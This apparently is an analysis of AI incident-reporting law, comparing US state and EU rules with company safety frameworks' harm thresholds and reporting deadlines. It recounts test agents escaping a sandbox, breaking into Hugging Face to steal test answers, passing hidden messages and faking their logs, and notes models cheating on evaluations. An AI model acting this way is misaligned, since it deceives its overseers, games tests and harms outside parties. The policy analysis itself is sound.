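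| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Unauthorized access to weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control that damages property |
| SB 53 as enacted, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The people and damage columns give each text's definition of a catastrophe. The last column matters more in practice, because events that kill 50 people are rare and hard to hide. Judged on the people and damage columns alone, the final laws look like the strictest of the recent versions.

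### The EU's one-death standard

One death is enough for an incident to count as serious under the EU AI Act, which does not require a catastrophe. The Act also covers serious harm to property, without setting a monetary threshold.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty is closer to the American laws than the postponed one on providers of high-risk systems. By default, it applies to models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report, so a break-in can be reportable under the code even if it injures nobody.

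If a general-purpose model contributed to one person's death by giving dangerous medical advice, its provider might have to report the death under EU rules. California's law would not count that death, because it covers a single death only if it resulted from stolen weights or loss of control. The EU rules are meant to track serious harm to people, while the state laws are meant to give warning of catastrophe. It is therefore especially important whether the state laws would cover a warning sign if one appeared.

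### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

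Later that month, Arnold and Llerena wrote about the case for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), checking it against each element of the state definition. They ruled out three of the four categories because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. One of the three was loss of control, even though that phrase describes the event fairly well in ordinary English.

The remaining issue is deception, and its first element is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. Another reading was that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. In July, no public information showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

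Better evidence came out a month later, in late August, from METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI had let investigate part of the episode. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is hard to explain as mere persistence, because logs are one of the tools developers use to monitor their agents. The case for this element now looks much stronger than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

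The second element requires the deception to happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The breach happened during an evaluation, but one designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to test whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business, so they considered this element arguably met. The statute's exception is narrower than Mission Local's description suggests. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering only incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude the breach completely.

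The last element, that the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena give two reasons to doubt that a break-in would meet it. Greater skill at hacking may not be enough, because most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions. A break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries also falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

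There is also a reasonable case that the breach qualifies under the fourth category. The legal definition of catastrophic risk names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved both, and lacked only the scale. The fourth category also depends on what an event demonstrates about risk, not how much harm it did, so the small losses at Hugging Face shouldn't decide the matter. But the law doesn't give a baseline for "increased", so a developer's lawyer could defend either answer. If OpenAI already believed that its models could do this, the breach may have confirmed a risk without increasing it.

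At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local quotes no explanation of which element was missing, and Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 is not meant to collect reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

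OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI. EU law may not have required the notification, since a company can report more than it must. Still, the event reached a regulator in Europe through a reporting system and reached California through a public announcement.

### Would the earlier drafts have covered it?

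Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". That is plausible but not certain. Neither SB 1047 nor New York's June 2025 text required proof of deception, and the New York text's categories of autonomous behavior and failed controls both fit the breach well. But both texts required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This requirement is much like the one that causes the most difficulty under SB 53, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting.

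The breach would have been harder to exclude under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which made loss of control reportable if it damaged anyone's money or property. Hugging Face was an uninvolved company that bore a real cost, so the main question would have been whether the agents' escape amounted to "loss of control", which the bill did not define. Nobody would have had to decide whether software can deceive, or how closely the theft of an answer sheet relates to a billion-dollar disaster. Removing property damage from this category probably did more than any other change between the drafts to take the breach outside the law.

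### Why legislators set the cutoff high

Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report which found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If models behave similarly in their developers' own tests, the July draft could have produced a constant stream of reports, because its category for deception had no condition about risk. The Office of Emergency Services has to review every report that a developer files. The risk condition probably kept the Hugging Face breach out of the law, but it also spares the office from reviewing a report every time a model fakes a test result.

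A high cutoff is also supposed to make the law predictable. The September analysis quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 imposed a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" and gave companies no extra time to investigate before reporting. A company that faces fines needs to know what it must report, and deaths and injuries are easier to establish than a change in risk. This argument works for three of the four categories but not for deception, where the drafters added conditions to limit the number of reports and made it harder to predict which incidents must be reported.

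After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, who advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. On this view, a special law for frontier models should leave ordinary fraud, faulty advice and routine data breaches to other laws and agencies. The trade groups also worried that a state office collecting detailed accounts of dangerous failures would become a target for criminals and foreign governments. OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

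Politics also mattered. Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill before signing the weaker one, and Hochul reportedly came close to vetoing New York's bill. Supporters of reporting could reasonably prefer a narrow law to none, especially if they expected to widen it later.

When Mission Local asked about the breach, a spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute does require the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a critical safety incident. In New York, by contrast, an office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the state's law and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might be able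 to ask for information about less severe events without a new statute.

### The arguments for a lower cutoff

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the government learns nothing new from a report about mass death. If 50 people die in an AI-assisted attack, the state will find out from hospitals and the news. Reports are most valuable for events that only the developer can see, and the injury requirement excludes many of these.

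They also think the state laws have the order backwards. Someone usually has to investigate an incident before deciding whether it shows increased catastrophic risk, but a report is meant to let the government start asking questions. The Hugging Face case supports this view, because the best evidence of deception became public in late August, more than two weeks after a state official said the breach fell below the threshold.

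They argue that the reporting burden is small. A report to California needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They consider a broad category reasonable for such a brief report, and the narrow definitions could apply to more demanding disclosures. They would require reports of weight theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also require reports of other information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, for example because it is unexpected or reveals a security failure.

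That last test describes well what a regulator wants to know, but a company's legal department would struggle to apply it because it would have to guess what the government already understands. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency write detailed rules and revise them as it learns. They also suggest collecting less urgent events in periodic reports and letting companies anonymize and aggregate some of the information. This would solve much of the flooding problem. A developer could count its models' attempts to cheat and send the total every few months, without writing up each one. Large developers must already send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries might also include such totals.

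GovAI's brief goes further and recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also counts near misses as incidents in its working definition. Under a law with a mass-casualty cutoff, though, someone has to specify which harm was narrowly avoided. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents did break in and a company suffered harm, so the breach was a near miss only if the harm avoided was a catastrophe. The regulator would then again have to argue about how close it came to one. GovAI's recommendation to cover incidents during evaluation deals with the breach more directly.

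Lowering the cutoff would also achieve little if the reports contained almost no information. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A compulsory report to California would have revealed even less. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to check that they fix the failures. It also faults the EU's system on this point, because OpenAI's notification did not trigger an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

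Voluntary disclosure only partly made up for the lack of a duty to report. OpenAI published the breach itself, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. But Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

By November, even Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic to SB 53, were calling for more. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they call it a "critical first step" but write that California will need to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. They describe the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. A law with that purpose is hard to defend if its incident category excludes the best-documented case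 of AI agents escaping a test.

### What changed after the breach

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the change would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. These would be incidents in which a model's conduct "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

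This wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach and includes no casualty figure. The word "could" might extend it to some near misses. But the wording would leave out a model that sabotaged its own developer, or one that harmed outsiders without touching confidential data.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists four other California bills that the company backed in September, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. None of these concerns the definition of a critical safety incident. In November, Singer and colleagues still described better incident reporting as a task for the future.

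The federal government moved faster, though without a statute. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for disclosing them.

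The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, together with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, issued voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers are training or evaluating AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

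This definition sets no minimum number of injuries or dollars. Whether an event counts depends on the word "significant" and on what the agent did to its operator's controls, so no one has to estimate how close the event came to killing 50 people. But the definition misses harm in which the agent does what someone tells it to, as the table shows. The table's entries for the hypothetical cases follow from the wording of each text, and a regulator might read some of them differently.

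| Event | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53, July 2025 draft | OpenAI's proposed wording | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state, but arguable | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Hackers steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | No | No, this is an ordinary cybersecurity incident |
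| Terrorists kill 40 people with a model's expert help | Probably not | Probably not | No | No, because people directed the model |

No column in the table covers all four events. The federal definition best covers agents that misbehave on their own, and the abandoned California draft best covers stolen weights. To get reports of all four events, a legislature would have to combine several triggers, because lowering the casualty threshold would add only the last event.

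Companies may also be less willing to give details as the duty to report expands. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and honestly. Deciding how much protection to offer is harder when the event has already harmed someone, as at Hugging Face, because the victim may need the same report to make a claim.

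## Severity thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies set thresholds for catastrophic harm before legislatures did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But companies apply these frameworks to what a model could do, so the result is a short list of risks to watch rather than a log of past incidents.

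### How a forecast of harm becomes a threshold

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first identifies a severe harm, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, and a way a model could contribute to it. It then specifies the ability the model would need to do so and builds tests to detect that ability. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model at this threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the next threshold, "Critical", needs them during development.

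OpenAI uses casualty figures only to decide which disasters are bad enough to plan for. After that, its staff test models for abilities and do not have to estimate a death toll. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time. The threshold does not require an attack to have happened. OpenAI placed Astra there because it had concluded that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

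Actual harm does not by itself bring a model closer to a threshold. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to 100 deaths, its rating would stay the same, because giving bad advice is not a capability that OpenAI tracks.

How a company responds to a threshold can also depend on its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards in this way only if it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

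Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and action too. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

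### The harm levels

OpenAI's two frameworks set different harm levels. In the Preparedness Framework, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That is close to the definition of catastrophic risk in the state laws. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its dollar figure is at least 200 times lower than the Preparedness Framework's. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

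Anthropic deliberately defines catastrophic risks in words rather than numbers, as risks of the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses the figures in SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons comes closest to a scale, covering weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current.

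The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without giving a number. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also gives no number, and describes catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 focuses on requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

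| Framework | Version | People | Money | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | From a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | No number | No number | Existential threats or destabilization of global systems |
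| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | No number | No number | Severe harm |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | No number | No number | Large-scale, devastating, potentially irreversible |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | From weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |

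Companies revise these documents often, so each entry applies only to the version shown. Anthropic (2026) published four versions between February and May 2026, before the one in the table.

The figures are less precise than they look, because a regulator can count deaths after an attack but nobody can test beforehand whether a model would contribute to 50 deaths or 5,000. A framework without a number can therefore be as strict in practice as one with a number, if both companies test for the same abilities. The harm level mainly affects which kinds of risk a company decides to test for.

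### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes that decision with five criteria. It puts a capability in a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the risk is:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level in the table.
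4. Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, its severe harms are "immediately felt", or are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them.

OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework, which likewise requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas currently qualify at OpenAI: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Others, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, are "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies in case they qualify later.

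The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes any risk that fails even one of its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework therefore covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. The first version, from 2023, had at least tried to allow for dangers that nobody had identified yet.

The fifth criterion excludes only harms that are both gradual and reversible, so a harm can meet it by being either sudden or irreversible. AI self-improvement is on the list because OpenAI considers the risk potentially irremediable, even though one sign of the Critical threshold is faster progress sustained "for several months".

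If insurers adopted a model that overcharged 100 million customers by $400 a year, and nobody noticed for five years, the total would be $200 billion, enough to count as severe. But the loss would build up gradually and the insurers could refund it, so the risk would fail the fifth criterion. A cyberattack that destroyed $200 billion of property in one afternoon would meet that criterion, even if the owners could rebuild everything. The overcharging might also fail the fourth criterion, since insurers could overcharge people without AI, though perhaps not on this scale without being caught.

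Deaths are harder to classify, because nobody can reverse them. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 3,000 suicides over three years. Each death is immediate and permanent, but a single death is far below the threshold for severe harm. Together the deaths are severe, but they happen gradually, and OpenAI could prevent later ones by changing the chatbot. Whether the risk qualifies therefore depends on whether the "outcome" is one death or all of them, which the framework doesn't specify. One could reasonably argue that 3,000 deaths are irremediable however slowly they occur. But a company that preferred not to track the risk could cite the word "immediately" and the fact that it could have changed the chatbot.

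When OpenAI announced the five criteria, it said they identify risks that it is a priority to "prepare in advance" for, and a time criterion serves that purpose. A company can release a model, watch for slow, reversible harms and correct its mistakes, but only safeguards already in place help against sudden or permanent harms. Safety testing takes time and skilled people, so it makes sense to focus it on harms that a company could not stop or reverse after release.

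This reasoning assumes that someone will notice the slow harm and act on it. In the insurance example, each customer sees only their own bill, much as a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection. The criterion also depends on whether a remedy is feasible, not on whether anyone is likely to use it. Refunding $200 billion is feasible, but the insurers would have strong reason to resist. A time criterion is therefore much easier to defend if the company also monitors for the harms that the criterion excludes.

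### Whether the 2026 documents keep the time criterion

As far as OpenAI's publications show, the five criteria still apply. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further and acknowledged that a broader approach was needed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite already in progress. But when OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 framework, and its *Safety* page lists no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

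The Frontier Governance Framework has no time criterion, but it applies its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion to "a single incident", which can have a similar effect. The Preparedness Framework has no such condition, so its much higher figures could include losses added up over several years. In the insurance example, the $200 billion loss would meet the Preparedness Framework's severity criterion but fail its time criterion. The same loss is 200 times the Frontier Governance Framework's money figure, but it would meet that figure only if five years of wrong bills counted as one incident. OpenAI introduces these figures with the word "including", so it could treat other severe harms as systemic risks too, but the text does not require it to add up small losses.

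Anthropic's policy has no general time criterion either, but one of its thresholds explicitly covers delayed harm from sabotage by AI systems that would permanently and considerably raise the chance of a global catastrophe. The sabotage might go unnoticed when it happens, and the catastrophe might come much later. Like OpenAI's fifth criterion, this threshold includes a slow harm only if it is irreversible.

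### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion was one of the risks that OpenAI tracked under its first framework. The company removed it in April 2025 and did not make it a Research Category either. OpenAI gave several reasons:

- Persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion.
- Many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards and laws for labeling AI-generated content.
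- Other rules already apply, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.
- It investigates misuse of its products, including covert influence operations.

OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. The fifth is a likely candidate, since opinions usually change gradually and can change back. However, a false story that spreads two days before an election could change the result, and a country can't easily hold the vote again when people learn the truth. The severity criterion may be the bigger obstacle, because the harm from a stolen election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

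Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm becomes more likely. The company said the addition put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold can include changes that build up over a series of interactions with a model, but it still requires harm on a severe scale.

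Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents. The Frontier Governance Framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, in line with the EU's code of practice, and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. The document describes three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

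OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defense here than testing before release. This is plausible for influence operations. A model that can write a persuasive post for a charity can also write one for a propaganda office, so a test of writing ability can't separate the two uses. Fake accounts and coordinated posting reveal a campaign, and these appear only once the model is in use. But OpenAI can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, and it may not find anyone to ban if the model itself is manipulating a user who did nothing wrong.

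Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for mass persuasion. It mentions manipulation mainly in connection with sabotage, where it recommends that developers look for evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users. Meta's 2025 framework covers only cybersecurity, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

### What happens after release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incidents after release only briefly. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework has no severity scale for such failures and no public list of them.

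OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is closer to an incident system. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, rate its severity, look for the root cause and check whether any law requires a report. OpenAI describes the plan's scope as broad and its definitions as "optimized for operational decision-making", but the framework doesn't include the definitions. The plan may well cover ordinary harms to users, but outsiders can't tell where its severity cutoff lies or whether it adds small harms together.

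Anthropic publishes "Risk Reports" that assess its models' capabilities, the threats the models pose and the protections in place. The reports assess overall risk, so an incident would be included as evidence rather than as an entry on a list.

Some incidents matter a great deal without coming near any of the harm levels. The breach of Hugging Face, together with early evidence of Astra's hacking ability, led OpenAI to pause part of its training for two weeks and keep its largest planned training run on hold. The company also set up a new alarm for training and testing. If monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule has no casualty threshold and doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company.

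### Do other policies cover the rest?

Both companies say their frameworks were not meant to cover everything. OpenAI set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic writes that its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This division is reasonable, because people deciding whether a model could help start a pandemic shouldn't also have to review every rude or mistaken answer. But it works only if the other policies cover what the frameworks leave out.

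AI companies seem to act on harms below their severity thresholds best when someone is deliberately misusing a model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but it has now combined rules from several sections into one section on deceptive campaigns, in force since November 12. It did not require a campaign to threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage before acting. OpenAI likewise published a report in October on operations it had disrupted.

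OpenAI also acts on threats of violence that fall far below its harm levels. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company said it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It was also restricting details about past mass attacks for all users and working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18.

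Usage policies offer little protection against harm to people who break no rules, because they mainly tell customers what they may not do. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot, for example, hasn't misused it. To prevent this kind of harm, a company has to change the product. OpenAI tried to do so with ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on August 18, 2026, the same day it announced the changes to its Preparedness Framework. The company was facing a series of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

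Outside evidence on the new version is discouraging. In October, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that extensive testing by the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. A few days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that safeguards meant to warn parents had not worked. Tests like these can show that a safeguard fails, but not how many teenagers are harmed as a result or that a Tracked Category would have prevented the failures.

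OpenAI has published a threshold for dangerous biological abilities, named an internal group to review the safeguards, and promised not to release a model that reaches the threshold until its safeguards are good enough. But neither of its frameworks has a threshold at which failures to protect teenagers would stop a release. The company can still fix or withdraw the product, but these documents give the public no standard for judging whether it should have acted sooner.

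OpenAI gave no breakdown of its 200 referrals, so readers can't tell whether violence linked to ChatGPT is becoming more common or the company is reporting more of it. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To help outsiders spot harms that develop slowly, that report would need to give rates as well as totals and count them the same way each time.

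## Time limits and how they change a count

Comparing harms from year to year requires deciding how long after an AI system's involvement a harm can still count. Most time limits in AI incident rules instead set how quickly a company must file a report.

Suppose a city uses AI software to rank emergency calls. On March 1, the software puts an urgent call near the bottom of the queue, and the ambulance arrives late. The caller dies of complications on September 1, and on December 10 a review traces the death back to the ranking. A latency window would determine whether a death six months after the error counts. An accumulation window would determine whether it can be added to other deaths from the same software. A reporting deadline determines only how soon the provider must report the death once somebody knows of the link to the software.

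A 15-day reporting deadline doesn't exclude harms that take longer than 15 days to appear. A provider that misses the deadline has broken the law, but the death it should have reported is still an incident.

### The deadlines

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the New York rule, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the Illinois one. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to warn an authority that can deal with the danger, such as the police.

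In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate reporting deadlines for incidents involving critical infrastructure, deaths and other serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a copy of the provision, also contains a two-day limit for a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several countries. In one form of it, the same operator commits the breach concurrently in at least three member states. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "concurrently" as simultaneously. If a provider's tool discriminated in France one year, Spain the next and Italy the year after, the breach would not meet that form of the definition, though it might meet the other.

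The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also requires the company to follow the first report with an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

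| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
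| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | Awareness of the serious incident, but the provider must report at once if it establishes a likely causal link sooner |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Awareness of the model's involvement |

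A short deadline gives the authorities an earlier warning but a less detailed report. Article 73 reduces this problem by allowing an incomplete first report, and the three states do so by letting developers amend their reports.

The start date for Article 73 itself is less clear. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the delayed high-risk obligations will now apply from December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so a literal reading could leave its original start date of August 2, 2026, in place. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and if they don't apply yet, the reporting duty would cover few systems.

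### Discovery, suspicion and proof

A 72-hour deadline can produce a later report than a 15-day deadline if its clock starts late enough. California's clock starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A developer could argue that discovery happens only once an investigation shows that the event meets every part of the legal definition, so a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. Postponement is harder under the "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois, which can start the clock before the developer's lawyers have reached a conclusion.

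If the agents' faked logs made the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident, California's 15-day limit would run from when OpenAI discovered the deception, which could be weeks after it knew about the break-in. The EU code's five-day limit runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI knew that by July 21 at the latest, so its five days would have ended by July 26.

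Article 73 requires a provider to report immediately once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspected link is enough. A final deadline also runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The deployer is the organization using the system, such as the city in the emergency calls example.

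The wording leaves some doubt about what the provider or deployer has to be aware of. A serious incident is defined as one in which an AI system leads to harm, so being aware of one seems to require knowing of some link to the system. On this reading, the report on the caller's death is due by December 20, ten days after the review. But the 15-day limit applies "in any event", which could mean that the outer limits run whether or not anyone has found a link. In that case, if the city knew on September 1 that the caller had died after a long wait, the report would be due by September 11, three months before anyone suspected the software.

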